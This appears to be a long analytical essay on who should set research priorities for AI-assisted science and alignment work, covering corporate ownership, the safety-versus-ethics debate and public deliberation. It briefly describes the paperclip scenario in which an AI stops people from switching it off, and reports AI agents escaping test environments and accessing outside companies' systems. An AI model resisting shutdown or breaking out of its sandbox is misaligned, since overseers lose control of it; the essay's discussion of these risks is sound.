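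Mathematics offers the clearest example so far. OpenAI announced ten results produced by one of its models and said that each resolved or advanced a long-standing open problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that some mathematicians objected to its approach. Well-known problems make good product demonstrations, so a company has a reason to choose them whether or not they are what mathematicians most need to know about. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that on 11 September 2026 more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that using such problems as a benchmark harms the subject. *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026) describes how a company can already pick the problems and release so much work that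 scientists organise their own activity around it. The same paper reports that in October the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence warned that letting companies choose which researchers interpret AI results could weaken mathematicians' control of their field and pull it towards company priorities.

In *It Is Time for a New Deal for Mathematics*, Guillen (2026) describes a patronage system in which the companies' chosen researchers get access to internal models, while other mathematicians get an occasional free month of a chatbot. He writes that companies have scientists sign confidentiality agreements before sharing internal findings, and that they publish successes without failures, though ten solved problems mean much less if the model failed on 10,000 others. He fears that universities could disappear or come to depend on a few corporations, and that research that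 doesn't benefit those corporations financially would become difficult. His possible remedies include partial public ownership of companies that rely on federally funded research, a special tax and a licence fee.

Guillen is campaigning, and his forecast goes well beyond the evidence. The companies do decide which problems their unreleased models attempt and who sees the results first. That doesn't mean mathematicians have abandoned other questions, and he offers no data that they have. OpenAI says it opposes what he fears, and the first principle in its *Public policy agenda* (2026) is to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". Outsiders can hold the company to that principle, but it doesn't by itself give them access to the company's internal models.

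In alignment science, one company can own the prioritizer, the model under study and the product that a bad finding would damage. That company has a motive to give a low rank to some studies, such as one on whether its chatbot keeps lonely users talking for hours. Only the record of company research can show whether owners act on that motive. Philanthropic funders, who pay for much of the work outside companies, also have their own priorities.

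### Older patrons, open models and rival owners

One answer to this view is that public agencies and disciplines have always steered research, as Jeannot concedes. Guillen complains that mathematicians overvalue famous open problems, so the companies partly adopted a preference the profession already had. He also traces the public's weak hold on AI to the 1940s, when Vannevar Bush, an adviser to President Roosevelt, successfully opposed a senator's plan for the government to own the patents from research it paid for. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, has also long had missions of its own. The fair comparison for Genesis is what the department funded before 2025, since the department never simply paid scientists to follow their curiosity.

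This weakens the claim that ownership is a new problem, but it leaves out speed. A researcher turned down by one agency could try another, or carry on with modest equipment at roughly her rivals' pace. If a platform makes its users several times faster, a researcher who carries on without it will fall much further behind than she used to.

Open-weight models are a more practical answer, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own machines. A university or a patients' group could operate a prioritizer with its own criteria, and no company could withdraw it or alter its instructions. Ranking is inexpensive by the standards of research. Comparing every pair among 100 proposals takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 comparisons, which a small organisation could afford. Users can keep the important choices even when they rent a model, as they do with OpenAI's models in the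 Unjournal's dashboard. *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* states the general principle that a model's supplier need not own the scientific institution around it.

But open weights make it much cheaper to rank research questions, not to study them. King lists what advanced AI-assisted science requires: computing infrastructure, data, publications, models, automated laboratories, instruments, technical staff and capital. An open-weight model supplies only one of these. A patients' group could rank a question first and then wait years for the means to study it. King wants funders to treat computing power, data and automated laboratories as shared facilities, as they do telescopes, and to support open models as well. He thinks the technology could spread scientific power or concentrate it, depending on policy.

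Open weights probably help alignment science more than most fields, because researchers can examine a downloaded model's internal workings and retrain it without asking permission. But some faults may appear only in the most capable closed models, whose owners still decide who can examine them. An open-weight model also comes with any leanings its developer trained into it.

The remaining hope is that competition between owners will widen the range of projects that get funded. If three owners each fund ten projects from the same pool of 100, between 10 and 30 projects get money, depending on how much their lists overlap. The lists of three companies after the same customers would probably overlap a lot, and those of a company, a government and a patients' charity much less. So the number of owners matters less than whether they want different things. Rivalry can also make owners' choices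 more alike. Trump justified Genesis as part of a race, and a government that believes it is in a race has reason to fund whatever its rival funds. Public and private owners can also be partners, as the government is with Nvidia and OpenAI in Genesis.

### Evidence that would decide it

One claim of the ownership view is that owners shape rankings to suit themselves. Researchers could test this by giving the same 200 alignment proposals to prioritizers run by an AI company, a government agency, a university and a charity, each with its normal settings. If the company's system consistently ranked proposals that might embarrass its products lower than the others did, and if those rankings changed when the system got a new owner, the view would be right about rankings. If the four lists differed no more than repeated runs of a single system do, ownership would matter little to the rankings,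 though it could still matter to funding decisions.

Genesis will provide a test of the same claim, because the energy secretary has to revise its challenges every year. Observers can record what each revision adds or drops and judge whether scientific results or a change of administration better explains the changes.

Jeannot makes the second claim, that questions outside the platform fade. Because the administration is hostile to climate research, a better test would use fields that officials left out but did not oppose, such as palaeontology. Researchers would compare these fields' share of grants, doctoral students and publications with that of similar fields on the Genesis list, starting some years before 2025. If the omitted fields lost ground while reviewers rated their proposals as highly as before, that would be good evidence for Jeannot's mechanism. If they held their share, or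 caught up by using open models and shared facilities, he would be wrong about the most worrying part of his argument. The department selected its first projects from the Genesis funding call only in July 2026, so a useful comparison is still several years away.

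## The two views on which safety problems should come first

A charity, a company and a university could want different rankings from the same prioritizer, because people who study the dangers of AI disagree about which harms to prevent first. Some would start with catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to mass death, lasting loss of human control or a comparable disaster. Others would start with present harms, such as discrimination, fraud or injury to users. Researchers often call the first camp "AI safety" and the second "AI ethics", although many people care about both. Developers take a side, knowingly or not, when they write the judges' instructions or decide which proposals enter the candidate pool.

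### Catastrophic risk first

People who hold this view often compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability, three criteria popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Scale is how much harm a problem could do. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into it, and tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring. A common formula multiplies them:

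good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first term measures scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. An extra $1 million increases a $10 million field's resources by 10%, but a $1 billion field's by only 0.1%. If the two fields' problems are equal in scale and tractability, the money does 100 times as much good in the smaller field.

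Estimates of scale usually rely on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives the example of a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations. If the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. Now suppose a disaster would kill all eight billion people, and a research project would lower its probability by one in a million. The project's expected benefit is 8,000 lives, so it ranks above a project certain to save 500, even though it will almost certainly make no difference. Longtermists, who see influencing the far future as a key moral priority, also count the people who would never be born. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts documented harms that affect thousands of people today with threats that could affect all future generations.

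Kasirzadeh sets out the usual argument that such a disaster is possible. Intelligence and goals are independent, so a highly capable system could have almost any final goal. A system can also reach nearly any goal more easily if it keeps running and acquires resources. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, people ask a superintelligent system only to make paperclips. It stops them from switching it off and turns everything within reach, including them, into paperclips.

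The disaster would also be irreversible. Engineers made flying safer by investigating crashes, but nobody would survive this disaster to investigate it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analyses podcast interviews, including one in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says that people can recover from a cybersecurity mistake but not from an existential disaster. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance in 2023, he answered that once everyone is extinct, the other issues no longer matter. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a critique of this view, quotes him alongside the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who considers digital minds that displace humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

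Funders use the same criteria. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about rapid AI progress when Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, entered the field in 2015. He wants it to keep betting on neglected and "sometimes weird" topics. Coefficient has tried to spread its money so that an extra dollar does about the same good in each of its funds. As its budget grows, Berger wants it to focus less on such marginal trade-offs and more on ambitious goals. He writes that better AI models made experimental safety research more tractable in early 2025, which left money and talent as the main constraints. He at first doubted that the work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, but he now sees continued fast progress as the default. Coefficient also helped pay for trials of a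 malaria vaccine, so its interest in worst cases does not mean it is indifferent to people who are suffering now.

Another argument is that markets and regulators already attend to present harms. A company whose chatbot insults customers loses business, and a rejected applicant can sue an employer whose software discriminates. Companies don't lose customers over a disaster that hasn't happened, and nobody could sue after extinction. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also describes a "scoping argument", the doubt that the recommendations of AI ethics are tractable. Making hiring fair, for instance, means changing employers as well as software.

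Silva's count of research papers gives the neglectedness claim some support. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 1,778 were mainly about fairness and discrimination, and only 28 were mainly about keeping control of untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. But the number of papers doesn't measure how well people are protected, and the count leaves out the preprints and forum posts where much research on catastrophic risk appears. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers those. It defines the field as technical work to prevent future systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world, and omits misuse, policy and indirect risks. A prioritizer that took its candidate pool from this review would rarely see a proposal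 on discrimination in housing.

### Present harms first

The case for putting present harms first begins with what researchers already know about them. Silva lists findings that face-analysis software makes more errors on some combinations of race and sex than on others, that a health algorithm in use referred too few Black patients for care, and that language models show covert racism in response to dialect. Researchers can count the people such a system affects, try a remedy and count again. A funder can therefore learn within a few years whether a project worked, and a prioritizer's developers would have real outcomes to test its rankings against. Nobody can check research on preventing a future disaster this way, because if the disaster doesn't happen, it may be unclear whether the research prevented it.

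These examples also count against the claim that markets already deal with present harms. Hospitals and insurers buy health algorithms, so a patient whom an algorithm scores wrongly cannot respond by no longer buying it, and she may never learn that it scored her.

She also had no say in whether to use it. On this view, describing a larger harm to more people later doesn't weaken her claim to protection. In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, titled their *Science* editorial "AI safety on whose terms?". According to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrow technical approach and called for "sociotechnical" safety, which studies AI as part of the society that uses it. In an account of a workshop held that November, Stanford's McCoy Family Center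 for Ethics in Society noted that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups.

Silva extends the argument with the theorist Sylvia Wynter's claim that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he stood for all humanity. Silva argues that AI safety does something similar when its leaders decide whose injuries count as catastrophe and whose count as bias. On this account, anti-Blackness, which people used to justify slavery and colonialism, is already catastrophic. Silva points to the safety frameworks in which AI companies say what would make them add safeguards. Companies write these frameworks internally and focus them on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's cover discriminatory outcomes.

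Silva also reports that only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Much of this gap follows from the definitions, because the ethics category consists of research on harm to people and groups, and the coding rules did not count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. Another finding depends less on definitions. Several papers show that toxicity filters, and training meant to make models behave, can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Researchers published these results as ethics, so someone who ranked only "safety" papers might never see the side effects of the safeguards they were ranking.

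Defenders of this view also doubt the evidence for distant scenarios. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI fail, immediate harms from AI, poverty, global health and climate change all gain in relative priority. The comparison in the example of the eight billion depends heavily on a guess. If the project lowers the chance of disaster by one in a hundred million instead of one in a million, its expected benefit falls from 8,000 lives to 80, and the project certain to save 500 would be expected to save more. There is no record of past extinctions to show which figure is right.

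The ethics statement in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sets out a related position, that the most urgent harms come from powerful states and companies deliberately using AI for surveillance, information control, automation of work and war. In those cases the system does what its owner wants, so research on making AI obey would not help the victims. On this view, a ranking should consider how likely a harm is now and who has an incentive to cause it, as well as how bad the worst case could be.

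The most hostile charge is that talk of extinction serves the companies, because a firm that warns lawmakers its product could end the world also advertises the product's power and draws attention away from what it does to people today. Gebru and Torres (2024) trace much of the safety movement to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. According to Silva, they argue that the movement promises utopia and threatens apocalypse, and that the threat has driven its members to try to build superintelligence first instead of stopping. Others worry about the word "safety" itself. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) criticised a speech by US Vice President Harris, arguing that it still tied policy firmly to "safe AI" even though it named threats to individuals and communities along with threats to humanity.

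The charge plausibly explains why companies like the subject, but a claim that suits a company can still be true. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats financial interests as one cause of the divide and says it would be simplistic to blame them alone. Silva's own count makes it hard to argue that extinction scenarios have taken over conference research, since nearly three quarters of the safety papers concern interpretability (the study of how models work inside), attacks on models to find their weaknesses, and training models to behave as intended. If catastrophic risk crowds out other concerns, it probably does so through money and political attention.

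### Attempts to join the two

One approach, which has a history in policy, is to define safety broadly enough to include both kinds of problems. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as matters of safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for the broad definition from the research literature. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks into eight types. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misread its input, and only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. They argue that presenting the field as a fight against extinction puts off researchers who come to safety from other directions, misleads the public about what the field does, and creates resistance to safety measures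 among people who doubt the predictions. They still want research on existential risk to continue.

Their search method partly explains why they found such a broad field. They looked for AI papers containing words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", whereas Silva put most work on reliability in a separate category and found a much narrower field. Their search also ended in November 2023 and left out online forums that are central to the debate on catastrophic risk. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes judging all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, without arbitrary divisions. That would usefully widen the range of projects a prioritizer considers, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh a fairer hiring system against a slightly lower chance of disaster.

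Kasirzadeh more fundamentally questions whether the two kinds of harm are separate at all. In the familiar "decisive" scenario, a single superintelligent system causes a sudden, large-scale event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

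The argument draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, and has four steps. A disturbance starts in one place, such as a flaw in a trading program. It spreads along connections to other parts of the economy, politics or the military. Feedback amplifies it, as when surveillance provokes resistance and governments respond with more surveillance. Finally, the system crosses a threshold beyond which a small shock can bring it down.

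Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. By then AI has flooded public debate with fakes, left homes and infrastructure open to hackers, normalised mass surveillance, eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs and eroded basic rights. None of these harms would have ended civilisation alone, but an AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information start rioting, governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

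Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as the spread and economic effects of COVID-19 showed. Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that the model is too complex to use, saying that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and simulations. These replies are reasonable, but the scenario shows only that such a collapse is conceivable. Nobody has estimated its probability, and COVID-19 also showed that a connected world can recover from a severe shock.

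If the theory is right, a prioritizer should value research on deepfake fraud both for protecting victims now and for preserving public trust. Kasirzadeh wants accumulative risks to receive as much research attention as decisive ones, with sector-by-sector monitoring alongside central controls on the most advanced AI. But Kasirzadeh grants that not every social harm has existential implications. The theory would give no extra priority to fixing a biased loan system that hurts a small group without weakening any institution, whereas people who put present harms first want to protect that group for its own sake.

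Another approach sets the philosophy aside and looks for methods that serve both sides. *Mind the Gap!* pairs the transparency that ethics researchers want with the interpretability that safety researchers study, and accountability with human supervision of complex systems. A tool that reveals what a model relies on could show that a hiring system uses postcodes as a stand-in for race, or that a model hides its aims from testers. The Stanford workshop also tried to bring the two groups together, putting safety researchers in conversation with specialists in fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

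So far, papers on AI safety and AI ethics have rarely engaged with each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,536 papers from both fields on how far they engaged with the other field and integrated its ideas, and checked some of the scores themselves. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers tried to bridge the fields critically, and 32 rejected the other field's framing outright. Most of those 32 came from ethics. One argument was that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. That objection dates from 2022 and has weakened since, as models have, according to Berger, reached benchmarks faster than most forecasters and experts predicted.

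Many disengaged papers had no reason to discuss the other field, since a better method for handling noisy data is useful whatever one thinks about extinction risk. More discouragingly, the 59 bridging papers mostly discussed values and governance, and none worked on making models robust against attack, a large topic in the disengaged group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest five joint problems: what tests of AI systems can prove, how safeguards interfere with one another, who should control open models, how multiple AI systems behave together, and how public oversight could restrain a race between developers. Work on interfering safeguards would cover the toxicity filters that harm speakers of African American English, so both camps have reason to rank it high.

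### Facts, values and trust

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also call for a vocabulary that separates disputes about evidence from conflicts of values. Koçak and colleagues tried something similar with interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, using language models to break each speaker's argument into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and causal claims. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, as they have with earlier technologies. But the comparison is between people who fear a catastrophe and people who don't, so it probably understates how much values affect which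 harm people put first.

Several disputes between the two camps are factual:

- How likely is an AI catastrophe, how soon could it come, and could people recover from the first serious failures?
- How much would research done now lower the chance?
- Do customers, courts and regulators correct present harms without help from researchers?
- Does work on catastrophic risk take money and attention from work on present harms?
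- Do present harms build up into a catastrophe?

Researchers could make progress on the third by following a sample of documented harms for five years and recording which were fixed and who forced the change. For the fourth, they could check whether grants for work on present harms fell in places where a new funder of catastrophic-risk research arrived. The dispute over the probability of an unprecedented disaster is likely to last longest.

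Even if the two camps agreed on all of this, their conflicts of values would remain. They could differ over whether a tiny chance of saving billions should outrank certain help for 500 people, and over how much weight people who may never exist should get relative to people alive now. They could also differ over whether a harm matters more when it falls on people who have long been mistreated, a question close to the centre of Silva's argument. No experiment can decide these questions, so developers who put numbers on them in a ranking are making a moral choice.

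Trust affects how people read the evidence. Someone who believes that companies profit from fear of extinction will discount a probability from a company's researchers, while someone who thinks critics of the industry underrate its technology will discount the critics' estimates. These two people could give present and catastrophic harms equal weight and still rank safety problems in opposite orders, because they would start from different estimates of the chance of disaster.

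## The view that the public should choose the questions

If no experiment can settle how much present harms should count against catastrophic ones, people have to decide, and on this view the public should do so, not the developers of a prioritizer. Hoda Heidari, who works on machine learning, and Aydin Mohseni, a philosopher, both at Carnegie Mellon University, defend a demanding version of this view in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They assume that AI does science more accurately, more efficiently and with less bias than people, so that better models won't make their argument obsolete, but they don't assume that it shares human values. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. People should use its answers, but somebody would still have to decide what to ask it and what the answers mean for people.

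Their test for handing a research task to AI has two parts. The first is human understanding, which means scientists must still be able to explain, defend and challenge the results on their own, and must keep the skills to do so. The second is human direction, which means accountable people must go on judging which questions matter and what the findings mean. A research prioritizer mainly has to satisfy the second part, so it may propose an agenda, but people have to choose one.

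Heidari and Mohseni divide authority over research. Stakeholders, meaning human institutions and the communities that research affects, decide on its goals, priorities and uses. Researchers decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations. For example, stakeholders might give high priority to the safety of teenagers who confide in chatbots, and researchers would work out how to study it. The division is less clear when a choice of method has moral consequences. A more sensitive test for deceptive models will usually raise more false alarms, and how many false alarms to accept depends on how bad it would be to miss a deceptive model. Heidari and Mohseni think the two groups sometimes have to make such decisions together.

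Supporters of human direction argue mainly that a society governs itself only if it can decide together what to pursue. They also have a practical reason, which is especially strong in alignment science. Until people can independently confirm that AI systems are reliable and pursue human ends, people have to do some of the checking themselves. A prioritizer for alignment science would help choose the research that could expose faults in systems like itself.

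The hardest case for this view is an AI that knows human values perfectly, since such a system could apparently choose on everyone's behalf. Proponents respond by comparing the choice to an election. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

The analogy is persuasive about who should hold power, but people accept many public decisions without a vote, such as which bridge an engineer repairs first. Because full deliberation takes substantial resources, Heidari and Mohseni would reserve it for important decisions, including research priorities, and delegate routine ones. The public might decide how to divide a safety budget among broad kinds of harm, and an AI could then rank the 200 proposals within each.

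### Kitcher's ideal

Their view of values comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who holds that scientific significance always depends on human interests. In "Organizing Inquiry" and the chapter after it in his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher asks what research a society should want. He rejects the simple answer, whatever a majority would vote for, which he calls "vulgar democracy". Most voters don't know what research could offer, so he expects them to favour quick benefits and a few fashionable topics.

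He compares a better procedure to a family planning a free evening. Everyone explains what they would like and why, they learn about the options and about one another, and they settle on a plan that nobody finds too unattractive. His ideal deliberators represent the range of viewpoints in a society. They first learn what each line of research could reveal or make possible and revise their wishes accordingly. He calls these revised wishes tutored preferences. After hearing one another out, they draw up a weighted list of the outcomes they want from research. If they can't agree on a list, they vote.

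Disinterested experts then estimate how likely each project is to deliver each outcome. For a single project, the expected value is

V = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where u is the weight that the deliberators gave an outcome and p is the experts' probability that the project will deliver it. An arbitrator uses these figures to find the best set of projects at each possible budget, within moral limits that the deliberators have agreed. Finally, the deliberators choose the budget and the agenda.

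Suppose the deliberators give a weight of 10 to reducing injuries from chatbots' medical advice and 30 to a reliable test for models that hide their aims. Experts estimate that Project A has a 60% chance of reducing the injuries and a 5% chance of producing the test, so it is worth 6 + 1.5 = 7.5. They give Project B chances of 10% and 20%, so it is worth 1 + 6 = 7. If the deliberators had given the test a weight of 40, B would have been worth 9 and A 8, with the same expert estimates. This calculation is much like the weighted sum inside a prioritizer, except that the public supplies the weights.

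Heidari and Mohseni cite Kitcher for the claim that deliberation among the people affected settles what is significant. His chapter, however, doesn't require the deliberation to take place. For Kitcher, science is "well-ordered" when its agenda matches what ideal deliberators would have chosen, however that agenda was set. He thinks that having a whole population imitate the procedure would quite probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because deliberation among real people is imperfect and costly. By that standard, a machine that correctly forecast what ideal deliberators would choose would be enough. The election analogy therefore has to rest on Heidari and Mohseni's own argument about authority.

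*Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* (Larroulet Philippi, 2019) argues that nobody could forecast what Kitcher's deliberators would choose. By 2011 Kitcher wanted them to represent every human perspective, including those of people not yet born. He predicted that they would investigate each disease in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how easy it is to treat. Larroulet Philippi replies that they might just as plausibly favour the worst-off patients or spend equal effort on each disease, and that there is no common measure for comparing health with education or cosmology. Panels of real citizens couldn't show what the deliberators would choose either, since they can't represent everyone or learn everything.

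If that is right, nobody could confirm that an AI had predicted the ideal choice, which supports Heidari and Mohseni's position. But a citizens' panel couldn't claim to have found the ideal choice either, only to have followed a fair procedure. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, goes further and argues that there is no reason to adopt the ideal.

### Would an AI that collects preferences do better?

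Heidari and Mohseni concede that scientists and funders already choose most questions with little input from the people affected. They see this as a reason to include more people, and they welcome AI that gathers the public's preferences and proposes agendas.

Kitcher uses an example, which he says may or may not be true, to explain why early neglect can last. Suppose most women would have preferred a contraceptive pill for men, but researchers ignored them and developed one for women. Because the female pill has a head start, a male pill is likely to cost more or have worse side effects even if both later get equal funding. Women may then keep choosing the female pill, although they would have preferred the male one at equal cost. The same could happen in alignment science. If the first tools serve laboratories worried about dangerous capabilities, the next project of that kind will be easier,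 and a prioritizer that rewards feasibility will rank it above a project for users nobody consulted at the start.

An AI that asked those users what they wanted might break the cycle. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested something close to this at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. They used three methods to have 746 people divide an AI safety budget among competing priorities. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played invented people. In another, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third and simplest, one AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself.

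Participants preferred having an agent to the single AI, but most preferred to speak for themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion in reported satisfaction, and 82% in fairness. People also changed their views more when they took part directly. This is weak support for the election analogy. A forecast based on what people wanted beforehand would miss that change, but the other participants in the discussion were AI agents, and someone who yields to a chatbot's arguments hasn't learned what her neighbours need.

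Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among agents that spoke for simulated people, to see whose agent got its way. They measured how close the group's budget came to each person's own:

similarity = 100 − ½(|a₁ − g₁| + |a₂ − g₂| + |a₃ − g₃| + |a₄ − g₄|)

where a is the percentage that the person wanted for a priority and g is what the group gave it. Someone who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got an equal split of 25 each would score 80. Scores rose when people told their agents to write longer messages, to cooperate less or to ask for specific numbers, and when an agent spoke later. The underlying model mattered too. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. So a person's say depended partly on which company's model spoke for them. Anthis and colleagues recommend such agents as an amplifier of human input, not a replacement for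 it.

In an earlier trial by the same researchers, agents only had to write a policy statement, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. Every discussion ended at the first opportunity. Lasting disagreement appeared once the agents had to divide a fixed budget. A developer who asks the public only for principles may therefore find a consensus that disappears as soon as one project has to be ranked above another.

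Asking people what they want doesn't by itself make a procedure democratic. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) counts voting, deliberation and selection by lot among the procedures that can be democratic, and considers a debating contest or a knockout tournament much less suitable. A prioritizer that collected the public's wishes and then had AI judges debate the proposals in pairs would closely resemble the debating contest.

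### Capture, companies and emergencies

Heidari and Mohseni accept that human deliberation can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests, and a panel that speaks for "the public" may consist of whoever had time to attend. Heidari and Mohseni therefore set conditions for using an AI's proposals. People must set the standards for judging the proposals, give reasons for those they adopt, keep the power to reject the rest, and make any overrides openly.

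The paper's disclosure shows how much AI help these conditions allow. Heidari reports that the wording of the two-part test came from Claude's suggestions, which she adopted with minor changes, but that she chose the name "human direction" for one part herself.

The conditions make capture easier to see but don't prevent it. If a panel moved a study of compulsive chatbot use from third place to fortieth, it would have to do so in public, but the users' chances of changing the decision would depend on the available appeals and the law. King suggests ways to involve affected communities earlier, such as public consultation, community representatives and agreements to share the benefits of research. He thinks this matters most where experiments put people at risk or use their data.

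Companies are a bigger problem for this view than slow committees. Kitcher considers the defence that citizens should set the agenda because the money is ultimately theirs. That argument doesn't apply to a laboratory that spends its investors' money, so citizens' claim has to rest on how the research affects them. Kitcher agrees that deliberators can't ignore those effects. Heidari and Mohseni admit that the scientific community's norms don't bind AI companies in the same way. They look instead to funders, who could require applicants to explain how they will keep control of AI-assisted work and could pay for publicly governed or open models. Neither measure would apply to a prioritizer that a company builds for its own staff.

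Heidari and Mohseni would let researchers hand the investigation and interpretation to AI, and postpone understanding the results, if a faster answer would save many lives. The stakes must be exceptional, stakeholders or their legitimate representatives must agree through a democratic process, researchers must disclose that they are making an exception, and the results must get priority for later study. Humans must still direct the research throughout, so AI never chooses what to study.

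Letting the public choose the questions would be too slow for some safety problems. Anthis and colleagues note that groups of AI agents have already escaped test environments and gained access to the internal systems of outside companies. A laboratory in that position can't wait for a citizens' panel. The sensible solution is for representatives to decide in advance what counts as an emergency and what researchers may do in one, as parliaments do with emergency powers. Most rankings concern next year's projects and can wait for a panel to meet. A company that believes it is in a race also has an incentive to call everything urgent.

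### Twelve researchers and their diaries

Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked how people who use chatbots as research assistants would shape the tools' values if they could. The team, mostly at Delft University of Technology, recruited 12 researchers in engineering, the social sciences and the humanities through personal academic networks. Participants first kept a diary of chatbot answers that didn't fit the situation, noting what they had asked for, what went wrong and what they did about it. Then, in four workshops of about three hours each, they compared entries and worked out which values were at stake. Each group agreed on one problem and sketched controls that might fix it.

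Most complaints concerned ordinary failures, such as invented sources and false confidence, but some involved the direction of research. One participant asked broadly for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another, designing a study, got advice that excluding people in a mental health crisis didn't fit the study's approach.

The participants' designs included sliders for trade-offs between values and a world map showing where an answer's material came from, with a compass to shift the focus. Other participants wanted daily limits on use, and several groups treated refusing to use the tool as a legitimate response.

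Nobody built these controls, and the participants often struggled to turn a value into a feature. Arzberger and colleagues warn that the controls could be only for show unless developers connect them to the model's behaviour, and that they could burden users with fixing a system they didn't build. Some participants didn't want to learn how to steer a chatbot.

The study is useful evidence about what researchers want from an assistant, but it doesn't address the public's choice of questions. Nobody ranked research projects, and all 12 participants belonged to the group to which Heidari and Mohseni give authority over methods. One group of participants wanted an assistant to help them work carefully with vulnerable people. The team hadn't set out to recruit those people, who might have asked for different controls or different research.

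## Whose judgments a ranking learns

Developers train or test their systems mainly on citations, senior scientists' ratings and the preferences of specialists. These judgments are easier to collect than the public's views on which questions matter, which developers rarely ask for. Each group of judges has its own stake in what researchers do next, and a system that learns to match a group's choices also learns its priorities.

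### Citations

Citations are the cheapest judgments to collect. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. They then define a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over its lifetime:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

where cₜ(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t, and E marks an expected value. By this definition, a paper that changes how hospitals work has no impact if nobody cites it.

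The team, mostly at Fudan University, formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers on the preprint site arXiv. The papers in each pair come from the same field and period, but one has many more citations. A language model reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them and picks one, and training rewards it for picking the more cited paper. In tests, the model saw each pair in both orders and scored only if it chose correctly both times.

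Training raised the larger of the two main models from 69.7% to 82.7%, just above GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended. It also did well on measures it had not trained on, picking the paper with the higher peer-review score at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, 88.5% of the time and the one with more online attention 86.3% of the time. Training still helped when both papers came from the same academic or covered similar topics, so reputation and fashion can't explain the whole gain.

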